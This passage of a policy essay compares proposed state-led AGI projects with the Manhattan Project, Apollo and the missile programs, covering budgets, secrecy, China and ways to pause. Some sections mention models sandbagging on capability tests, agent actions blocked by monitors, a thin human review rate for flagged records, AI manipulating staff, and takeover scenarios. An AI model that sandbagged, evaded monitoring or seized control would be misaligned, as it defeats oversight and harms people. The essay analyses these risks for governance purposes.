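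Congress ordered the rocket when the pressing problem was what would happen to the shuttle's workers and suppliers. The rocket's defenders can fairly say that it has found a use in the years since. It works, it has carried a crew, and China's plan to land its own astronauts on the Moon by 2030 has given the United States a rival again.

### The mission or the organization

In these cases, mainly the organization perpetuated itself. NASA's contractors laid off most of Apollo's workers, hundreds of thousands of people, but the centers, the permanent staff and a smaller group of large suppliers remained. Human spaceflight also continued, which gave them all work. They could not keep the Moon landings going without a president who wanted them, but they could usually find another program.

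In 1970, NASA's leaders canceled two Moon landings to save money for future projects. The Saturn V rockets they already had for those flights ended up as museum exhibits. The most important of the future projects was the shuttle, which could not go to the Moon but could keep the agency flying for decades. The decision showed that NASA's leaders valued the agency's future more than additional landings, which was sensible given that they were responsible for that future.

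## Proposals for state-led AGI projects, and what governments have done

In a state-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, a government would direct the work and largely fund or own it. Advocates usually cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo as a model. Groves had to build most of the Manhattan Project's factories from nothing, but private companies already lead AI development, so anyone designing a state-led AGI project has to decide what to do with those companies.

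### Five designs

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential proposal, *IV. The Project*, as a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI companies and cloud providers to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that would work for the government much as Boeing works for the Pentagon. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Aschenbrenner called this a forecast, but he also argued for it, because he thought that no startup could protect AGI from Chinese spies and that it should not be under a chief executive's command.

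That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put an AGI program first among its recommendations. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give AI equipment a "DX Rating", the highest priority for defense orders. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that the rating would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sells, but would not let it seize anyone's property. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but it gives the idea only a short passage in nearly 800 pages and does not say who would lead the program, whether the companies would merge, or whether foreign researchers could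 take part.

For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how the US government could build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. They concluded that the Department of Energy should probably supervise the project, but that companies should run it day to day, because most of the specialists doubted that the government could. Investors would keep paying to make the AI more capable, in return for a share of the profits. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI, which investors have little reason to fund.

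In January 2026, the research organization Forethought published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, a body that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban the most advanced training runs outside the project.

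In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers an alternative to a government project. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate these companies and could block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalize them. Bostrom notes that the present arrangement is already roughly like this.

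| Design | Who commands | Who pays | Who owns the result | What is secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | the government, through a joint venture | Congress | the venture, with military uses reserved for the government | the research, the trained AI and much of the staff's work |
| The Commission | not stated | Congress | not stated | not stated |
| Harris and Harris | the Energy Department supervises, companies operate | investors, and Congress for security and control | not settled, but investors share the profits | the research, the trained AI and many major decisions |
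| Forethought | member countries, voting by their stake | members and other investors | the shareholders | the trained AI, in encrypted parts |
| Bostrom | company boards, under government rules | investors | shareholders worldwide | what a company normally keeps secret, with extra security if the government insists |

Aschenbrenner expected researchers to accept "extreme vetting", "constant monitoring" and "reduced freedom to leave". But he did not want the project hidden from Congress, as the Manhattan Project was in the 1940s, and he suggested that the Senate confirm its main officials. Harris and Harris want several leaders to approve each major decision and researchers to be able to warn the overseers without going through their managers. They admit that these checks conflict with security, which requires the group in charge to stay small. Most of their sources are anonymous and they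 blacked out parts of their report, so it is hard to check their claims, including the claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company.

Forethought's plan would give the United States 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these decisions, but it would need at least five other founders to pass one. To stop the United States from taking over, every founding government would have access to kill switches in the data centers and would hold part of the encrypted AI. But half of the data centers would be on American soil, where American officials could presumably disconnect a switch before anyone used it. The plan's author favors it only tentatively, and concedes that an American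 project would be less bureaucratic and probably easier to keep secure.

Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than an American project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. Americans make up 4.2 percent of the world's people. If they shared a national project equally and nobody else had any part in it, the coefficient would be:

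1 − 0.042 = 0.96

Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the ownership of stocks worldwide, which is only slightly more equal. The estimate is also a better measure of who gets the money than of who has control, since in his example some shares carry 1,000 votes each and might go to the founders. His better argument is that courts and investors have long experience of defending property rights, while nobody has experience of running a new institution for AGI.

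### What the money would buy

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American national output, and NASA during Apollo took about 0.8 percent. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, calculated what the same shares would come to today. Their figures imply an output of about $30.5 trillion:

0.004 × $30.5 trillion = $122 billion a year

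0.008 × $30.5 trillion = $244 billion a year

They then supposed that a project spent the larger amount every year for three years and used all its chips for one 100-day training run. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

1. Hardware takes 80 percent of the money. Chips give 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, so three years of spending buy as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years at the first year's prices:

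   0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion = $779 billion

2. Each dollar buys 22 billion operations a second:

   $779 billion × 22 billion = 1.7 × 10²² operations a second

3. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. The chips run at 40 percent of their top speed on average, but using less precise numbers doubles that speed:

   1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales of AI hardware. If the project got most of the chips in the United States, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and 500 times as many as the largest training run when they wrote. They thought a national project could reach this scale by the end of 2027, about two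 years ahead of the existing trend.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, while New York City uses an average of 5.7. The estimate for the chips may be too low, because Berg and Ho seem to have assumed that a chip running at 40 percent of its top speed uses only 40 percent of its full power, when it normally uses much more. They did not expect power to delay the project, since companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could claim priority for equipment.

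Private spending has grown so much since then that these budgets no longer look very large. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year:

$244 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.24

$122 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.12

A government that spent the same share of the economy as Apollo did would therefore add about a quarter to what companies already spend, or about an eighth if it matched the Manhattan Project's share. A state could probably contribute more by concentrating chips than by buying them. Epoch AI finds that the top AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, and Berg and Ho estimated that merging American resources would give the largest project four or five times the computing power it would otherwise have. But those chips are already in use, so their current users would have to give them up.

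Government money would matter more if private money ran short. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow the difference, but only while lenders expect AI to be profitable.

### Whether rivals would let it finish

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, object that other countries would sabotage a project like the Commission's before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. Their argument has four steps:

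1. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate its rivals, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear forces.
2. If the state lost control, the AI would endanger everyone.
3. Its rivals would therefore be risking their survival by waiting, whichever they thought more likely.
4. They could also do something about it, because large data centers are easy to find and hard to defend.

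Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They expect rivals to start with spying and covert sabotage. A hacker or an insider might, for example, corrupt the training so that the finished AI performed poorly and nobody knew why. If that failed, rivals could launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data center itself. Building it underground could take three to five times as long and would not keep out insiders or hackers. A large share of the top researchers an American project would need are Chinese citizens.

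Harris and Harris accept much of this. Everyone they asked agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much energy to hide, so they expect China to know about it from the start and try to disrupt it. But they argue that China would also try to disrupt a private company that came close to superintelligence, probably after stealing its work, so leaving AGI to companies would not avoid the danger. They want the project to include operations against rival programs from the first day. Aschenbrenner also thought that only a government could protect the data centers, but he wanted to encourage other countries to cooperate by sharing the peaceful benefits with those that gave up their own attempts.

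The reply shows that private development is also dangerous, but not that it is as dangerous as a state-led project. A government that announces a race for a permanent advantage gives its rivals a clearer reason to attack than a company selling software does, and sabotaging their programs would give them another reason.

Hendrycks and colleagues may be too confident that rivals would sabotage an AGI project. As they mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Soviet agents at Los Alamos copied the design of the American bomb but, as far as anyone knows, never tried to sabotage it. The best precedent for sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so an attack on the United States or China would be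 much riskier. The attacker would also need to know how close the other side was to succeeding, which is hard to judge from satellite images of data centers.

### The Genesis Mission

By December 2026, no government had publicly started a state-led AGI project. A secret one is possible, though its energy use would be hard to hide at full scale. The United States has a large AI program that officials compare to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in science.

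President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025 (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). In the order, the White House (2025) called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes the plan as a single AI platform that combines the government's scientific data and supercomputers. Researchers would use it to train scientific models, test hypotheses and automate experiments. The Department of Energy (2026) says the aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

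The first 278 projects, which the department selected in July 2026, hardly resemble a centralized program. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that $293 million was available:

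$293 million ÷ 278 = about $1.1 million each

The largest project was set to receive $60 million over three years to help build nuclear plants faster and more safely. The amounts were not final, because selection only allowed the applicants to begin negotiating for the money.

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a larger commitment by the government as a whole. More than 15 agencies will work on problems that include childhood cancer, the electricity grid and 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. Five billion dollars is about half a percent of what companies spend on AI in a year. Companies and other partners have promised at least $800 million more, partly as computing time and access to their existing AI models. So in this program the government mostly uses the companies' AI and does not direct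 how they develop it.

Building AGI is not among the problems listed for Genesis, and it is not a new attempt to do what the Manhattan Project did. The comparison has some basis, however. Genesis gives new work to the Energy Department's laboratories, which grew out of the wartime program, and one listed problem is to speed up the design and testing of parts for nuclear weapons.

### The White House accord

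The US government's main agreement with the companies trying to build AGI is voluntary. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on September 29, 2026. The agreement covers subjects including internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

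In early December, the White House announced that the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also scheduled January reviews by their boards.

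The government does not direct, fund or own the companies' work under this accord, and the companies hire their own auditors. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Vice President praised working with AI companies over regulating them. The White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even if the commitments were binding, the accord would be closer to Bostrom's model than to a Manhattan Project, because private companies would still be building AGI with private money.

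The government has not created the program that the Commission recommended, though the administration's language can suggest that it has. On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration says that the country is "in a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win. This sounds much like the Commission's recommendation, but the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The same site offers "SI literacy" to schoolchildren and calls Genesis an "SI-for-Science" initiative.

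### China

Aschenbrenner and the Commission both justified an American project by competition with China, so it matters whether China has one. Harris and Harris thought it might have taken the first step in January 2025, when it announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI. They valued this at what the money would buy inside China, which gives twice as much as the ordinary exchange rate:

1 trillion yuan ÷ 3.64 = $275 billion

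1 trillion yuan ÷ 7.3 = $137 billion

The money was financing that the state-owned Bank of China promised to AI businesses over five years, or between $27 billion and $55 billion a year. It is a large industrial subsidy spread over many companies rather than a budget for one project. This resembles what the Commission itself described as China's usual approach of supporting whole industries that the government considers important. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, is mainly about getting industry, science and public services to use AI.

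There is more evidence that the Chinese state is guarding its AI companies. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek, a leading one, made some employees hand in their passports because they might know state secrets. Local officials reportedly told recruiters to stop approaching DeepSeek's staff, and potential investors had to go through the provincial Communist Party first. These measures would be useful in a state-led project, but a government might also take them only to protect a successful company's secrets.

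China might be able to start a project quickly. Hyperdimensional quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who said in 2024 that China could build an enormous data center in six months and fill it with chips from across the country, but had not yet tried. If the American government announced an AGI project, China would have a strong reason to try.

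## How an AGI project would compare, and whether it could be stopped

Although no state-led AGI project has left archives to search, there is enough evidence to judge roughly which of Mumford's six features one would have. The published designs are fairly clear about who would give the orders and what would be secret, and AI companies already do the work that such a project would take over.

### Who would command it

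Aschenbrenner's project would have a single, identifiable command, because the government would direct one joint venture. The Commission's version might not, because the Commission named no leader. The Energy Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several companies would all have claims, and the history of Thor and Jupiter suggests that Washington might settle them by giving everyone a share.

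Leaving AGI to companies does not disperse power widely either. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear attack, with the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, who decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to approve a launch. A government AGI project would take the decision to release models from several company heads, who at least compete with each other, and give it to a president or a small board.

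### What secrecy would do to safety knowledge

Most of the designs would keep the trained AI secret, and some would keep the research secret too. Secrecy is a problem because AI research includes research on how AI goes wrong. If one team finds that its model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities, every other team with a similar model needs to know. Under compartmentalization, the finding goes only to people whose tasks require it, and somebody has to decide in advance who they are. The Army got this wrong at Oak Ridge, where it had not realized that plant workers needed to know about neutrons.

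In 2026 the American government tried to restrict one branch of AI research in this way. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling officials about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

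VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes sources who say all three did, Anthropic from October and Google in November. On December 2, the NSA publicly advised switching to newer forms of encryption. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

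This seems to have been a sensible use of secrecy, since the public learned how to protect itself without learning how to attack anyone. But it worked because there were already encryption standards that used different mathematics and didn't have the same weaknesses. A project that found a dangerous flaw in its method of training AI might have no safer method to recommend, in which case it could only tell other laboratories to stop, and they would want to know why.

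Pausing also has a downside. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies stand to benefit from this argument, but cryptographers have long trusted a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

According to The Jerusalem Post, the NSA is considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, claiming a first look at important findings, and limiting what the companies' customers can do. It is unclear whether these would be formal rules. Requiring clearances would give the government some of the control over researchers that Bush had wanted over physicists in 1942.

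VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves of this, though he compares it to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, company heads have less freedom than Gibbons suggests. This arrangement comes closer to Mumford's monopoly of knowledge than the cryptography pause does, because outsiders cannot check the agency's judgments. A company that does not know why officials rejected a rival's model could easily build one with the same fault.

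### A project that needs few workers

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes 90 percent of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French report on the company's stock market filing.

Research is harder to measure than code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how the work in each category was done, and a separate Claude model graded it on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August,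 Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

Mumford wrote in 1964 that centralized systems are most efficient "when those who work it have no mind or purpose of their own". He thought automation had already freed the system from its dependence on disobedient people. He was premature, since Apollo needed hundreds of thousands of people, but his claim may be coming true in AI research, where Aschenbrenner's secure site would hold only a few hundred researchers.

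If a project needs few workers, not many people have the chance to refuse. Refusal also had limited effects in the past. The workers who quit the Manhattan Project forced managers to improve pay and living conditions, but neither they nor Rotblat changed what the project was for. Together, the physicists could have stopped it, but no group of scientists will have that power once AI can do the research.

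For now, an AGI project would depend on a few hundred researchers who are hard to replace, and they could probably stop it by leaving together. They may never be in such a strong position again. The project would also need thousands of electricians and builders for its data centers. They could quit too, as the steamfitters did at Hanford, but managers could replace them more easily.

Mumford assumed that machines have no purposes of their own. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, a statement by the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that nobody has a reliable way to make an AI smarter than people share their goals. Today's AI agents already attempt things that their developers have to prevent. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and a monitoring system blocked about 0.002 percent of them before they took effect:

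1,000,000,000 × 0.00002 = 20,000 blocked actions

Many of these were probably ordinary mistakes. But a worker who refuses an order to harm people protects them, and there is no reason to expect an AI's disobedience to generally do the same. Developers can train AI to refuse harmful orders, but whoever controls the training decides which orders count as harmful, and in a state-led project that would be the government giving the orders.

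### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this argument to whole societies. They think people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work.
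2. The need for human work is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
3. If AI does the work, people lose wages, and with them much of their power as consumers. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them.
4. The losses reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

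The security forces are the clearest case. A government today cannot antagonize its soldiers and police too much, because they can disobey or let others overthrow it. Automated forces would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments will find AI officials attractive because, if they stay under control, they do not take bribes, build up their own power or object on principle. The construction managers at Chelyabinsk-40 kept workers Beria wanted removed, which AI officials under his control would not have done.

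As evidence, they cite "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This is suggestive, but Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions can evidently outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a chip shortage or a treaty could interrupt it.

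Competition among companies could produce gradual disempowerment even without a state-led project. The particular danger of a state-led project is that it might give one government a new source of income and a replacement for its soldiers at the same time.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome in which people grow richer, perhaps through investments or a basic income, while gradually losing influence over the economy and the state. This is close to Mumford's magnificent bribe. But the government needed the people of Richland to run its plutonium plant, and they eventually got to govern their town. People who lived on a share of AI profits would have no work to withhold, so they would find it harder to object if the government reduced their share.

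Aschenbrenner expected the AGI project's staff to accept monitoring and limits on leaving in return for working on what he considered the most important project in the world. Physicists at Los Alamos worked under similar terms.

It would be easier to say who was answerable for a project run by a president, a board and a few hundred researchers than for one the size of the Manhattan Project. It might be much harder to say who had understood what the AI was doing. At Anthropic, automated systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look, and about 50 go to a person:

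50 ÷ 100,000 = 1 in 2,000

The rest may well be harmless. But if one of them led to a disaster, the person responsible could truthfully say they had never seen it. Under Thompson's standard, attention would then turn to whoever had decided that 50 a week was enough.

### The case against the Manhattan analogy

Critics of the analogy think it misdescribes AI so badly that it leads to bad policy. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world compares to publicly releasing a powerful, general capability that users can improve. The government kept the bomb it built, whereas AI companies release their products to anyone, and each release involves another dangerous decision. Much of the possible harm comes later, when a user turns a model to a malicious purpose such as a cyberattack.

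The historian Adam Tooze argues that AI is not a new Manhattan Project, and thinks the main difference is who pays (*الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, 2026, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column). The Manhattan Project was government industrial policy, while AI grew out of search engines and online advertising in private companies, which first paid for it with their own cash and now depend on Wall Street. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe and call for limits on the pace of AI, people suspect them of trying to protect their businesses from competitors. Tooze also notes that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities, but that the danger to civilizations arrived with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

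Private companies profited from the nuclear programs. Tooze cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed. But DuPont could not sell plutonium to the public, as AI companies can sell access to their models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier.

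In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), a former American diplomat and the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer argue that Apollo is a better model for an AGI project than the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project built one device for one purpose, whereas AGI would be useful in many fields, and the country that applied it most widely would gain the most. They think a secret military project would also destroy public trust. They point to nuclear power, which they say has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years but still suffered from its association with weapons. They add that a race to build data centers and power plants would favor China, which is very good at large construction projects.

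The program that Chessen and Martell propose would be open and civilian. It would spread AI through schools, small businesses and public services, fund research on safety and on neglected technical approaches, collect data, build power plants, and negotiate with China. This is sensible advice about trust, but it overlooks that Apollo ended because it had one task and a deadline. The proposed program has seven aims, none with an obvious end, and several would bring money to almost every congressional district. It would probably be much harder to cancel than Apollo, though more open than the Manhattan Project.

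An AGI project would also lack a clear moment of completion. The bomb test in New Mexico had plainly worked, but people could argue for years over whether an AI matched humans at "nearly all" intellectual work, and those running the project would have an interest in the answer.

The critics are right about the origin, the money and the product. But a project can have the features Mumford described whether or not a government starts it from nothing. A state-led project would take over an existing industry whose companies have their own investors and allies in Congress, so the missile programs are probably a better comparison than the Manhattan Project.

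### Four conditions for stopping

Whether an AGI project would grow without regard to its purpose depends on whether anyone could stop it. Four conditions seem to have mattered most in the past:

| Condition | Apollo, which ended | Land-based missiles, which continue | A state-led AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible goal | a landing shown on television | deterrence, which has no end | none that everyone would recognize |
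| An open budget | annual votes in Congress | annual votes, hidden at first for the bomb | a public total, perhaps under long contracts |
| Trustworthy news of rivals | the Soviets had clearly lost | poor before satellites, better since | data centers visible, software hidden |
| A paying constituency | contractors and the places around NASA's centers | bases, suppliers and the Air Force | chip and power companies, and perhaps customers |

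A government could partly make up for the missing goal by defining one in advance. It might commit to stopping once an AI passed certain tests, or once the project had built a specific tool for medicine or defense. The Commission's call to race to acquire AGI makes this difficult, because a country in a race can always decide that its lead is too small.

The budget would probably be more open than Groves's, since hundreds of billions of dollars a year would be too much to hide under a budget line like "expediting production". But the Commission also recommended multiyear contracts, which help companies plan but would weaken the annual vote that made Apollo fairly easy to shrink.

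Good information about rivals would help, but it would not be enough. The Manhattan Project continued after the discovery that Germany had no bomb, while bad estimates of Soviet missiles helped produce a much larger American force. Similar mistakes are easy to make about AI because a satellite can photograph a data center but not a better training method. The American companies kept their discoveries in cryptography secret for months, and a Chinese laboratory could presumably keep a discovery secret too.

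Customers are the newest element. Anthropic's revenue for six months came to two-thirds of NASA's entire budget for 2026:

$16.3 billion ÷ $24.4 billion = 0.67

A state-led project that sold its AI could eventually pay for itself, and Congress could then no longer stop it just by withholding money. Its customers would also object to losing a tool they used every day. But a government could halt work on more powerful models and leave the existing ones on sale, which would anger investors more than users.

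By these conditions, an AGI project looks more like the missile programs than like Apollo. The best reason to stop it might be a danger that appeared halfway through, but it is hard to find a major program in either country that stopped for that reason. When Parker shut down processing at Hanford because of contamination, the Atomic Energy Commission reversed his decision within days.

### Building in a way to stop

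*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make a US AGI project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the country should have one. Its most important advice is that the project's leaders should be ready to give up the race and turn to diplomacy if they learn that they cannot build AGI safely in the time available.

She also describes how an emergency pause could work:

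1. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger can have a training run halted. They tell a designated colleague, who has had no contact with the AI, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within about an hour, they explain their reasons to the project's internal monitors.
3. If the danger seems credible, the case goes within hours to a board of technical experts and a senior official. Longer pauses need approval from higher up.
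4. Before training resumes, the technical team has to convince the board that it is safe.

The President could order a halt as well. The board would also vote at fixed points, including before training began, before staff used a new model in their own research, and before the model got access to more systems. Going ahead would take more than a simple majority, and Congress would give the board's decisions legal force.

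Hastings-Woodhouse borrows much of this from other industries. Toyota lets anyone on a production line pull a cord to stop it. American nuclear regulators expect a reactor's designers to show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. She wants the AGI project to meet a similar standard, but she concedes that nobody can yet make a complete safety argument for AI much more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses will likely be necessary.

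She also proposes a formal way for workers to disagree. A panel from outside the worker's chain of command would hear the complaint, and a representative could present it so that the worker could stay anonymous. Rotblat had to leave Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why. Under these rules, he could have put his argument to people with the power to act on it.

The Sentinel missile survived a similar rule, the Nunn-McCurdy Act, with the approval of the department that wanted the missile. Requiring the project to stop unless the board approves would likewise achieve little if the board's members owed their positions to people who wanted AGI quickly. The board would also need authority to question the goal itself, which the Sentinel review lacked.

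Automation would also make it harder for people to notice the danger, which they must do before they can halt the project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants limits on how much authority AI gets in research, and more human oversight as the work speeds up. These measures are right in principle, but they would slow the project, and a government that feared losing to China would be tempted to relax the limits.

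### The momentum of competing companies

Without a state-led project, the companies would continue their own race, which may be just as hard to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, finds that Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work on its own, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to coordinate on a slower pace. Its main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it says it will lose to rivals otherwise. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is more than three years of spending at Apollo's share of the American economy:

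$800 billion ÷ $244 billion a year = 3.3 years

The company has momentum in Hughes's sense because it has contracts, equipment and staff suited to building larger models, and it needs the revenue from those models to pay for them.

A single government project could avoid part of this problem. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was getting ahead. A government project could set the same limit for everyone in the country, with no domestic rival to exploit it.

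Tegmark objects that such a project would start "a suicide race" with China, which would leave no time to solve the problem of control and give people every incentive to hand decisions to the AI. His objection is persuasive against the Commission's version, whose stated purpose is to race. It is weaker against a government project meant to slow AGI development, but nobody in Washington has seriously proposed one. An organization built to make AGI would also soon have staff and suppliers who wanted to finish it.

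The pause in cryptography research suggests a third possibility. According to Reuters' sources, the government got three competitors to stop work that it neither owned nor paid for, and Anthropic apparently stopped before Google did. But these companies don't sell code-breaking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make the decisions about it, though he called encryption "a little bit of special case". Stopping improvements to their main products would cost the companies far more, and they would probably resist such a request unless a law required everyone to stop.

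A government that only regulates AI has less to lose from a halt than one that also builds it. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both safety and plutonium production at Hanford, and in 1948 it put production ahead of safety.

### A plan for deliberate delay

AI 2040's *Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, describes how governments might slow AI down. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries keep developing AI, but slowly. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the countries deliberately enter a standoff in which they could destroy each other's computing power.

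The plan responds to two dangers. Larsen and colleagues expect that if the current race continues, people will lose control of superintelligent AI. Even if a company kept control, its leaders might have the world's only superintelligences for some months, which could be enough to take over the world. They do not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily.

Public research would provide more trustworthy information about rivals than any spy satellite could, and it would let outside scientists check the safety work. The threat to computing power resembles the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues predicted, except that governments would agree to it. The plan is less reassuring about investors, because dozens of companies would be near the front and the investors in each might press to end the delay early.

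Complete openness would also conflict with Anthropic and OpenAI's decision in December 2026 to withhold their methods for finding weaknesses in encryption. Few governments would want those methods published. An agreement would probably need an exception for dangerous findings, and each government would then have to trust the others not to use it to hide ordinary progress.

Larsen and colleagues recommend the plan but do not expect governments to carry it out. They wrote it as a detailed story because they think many AI policies look much less plausible once somebody tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. Even in their story, the plan works imperfectly and only just in time.

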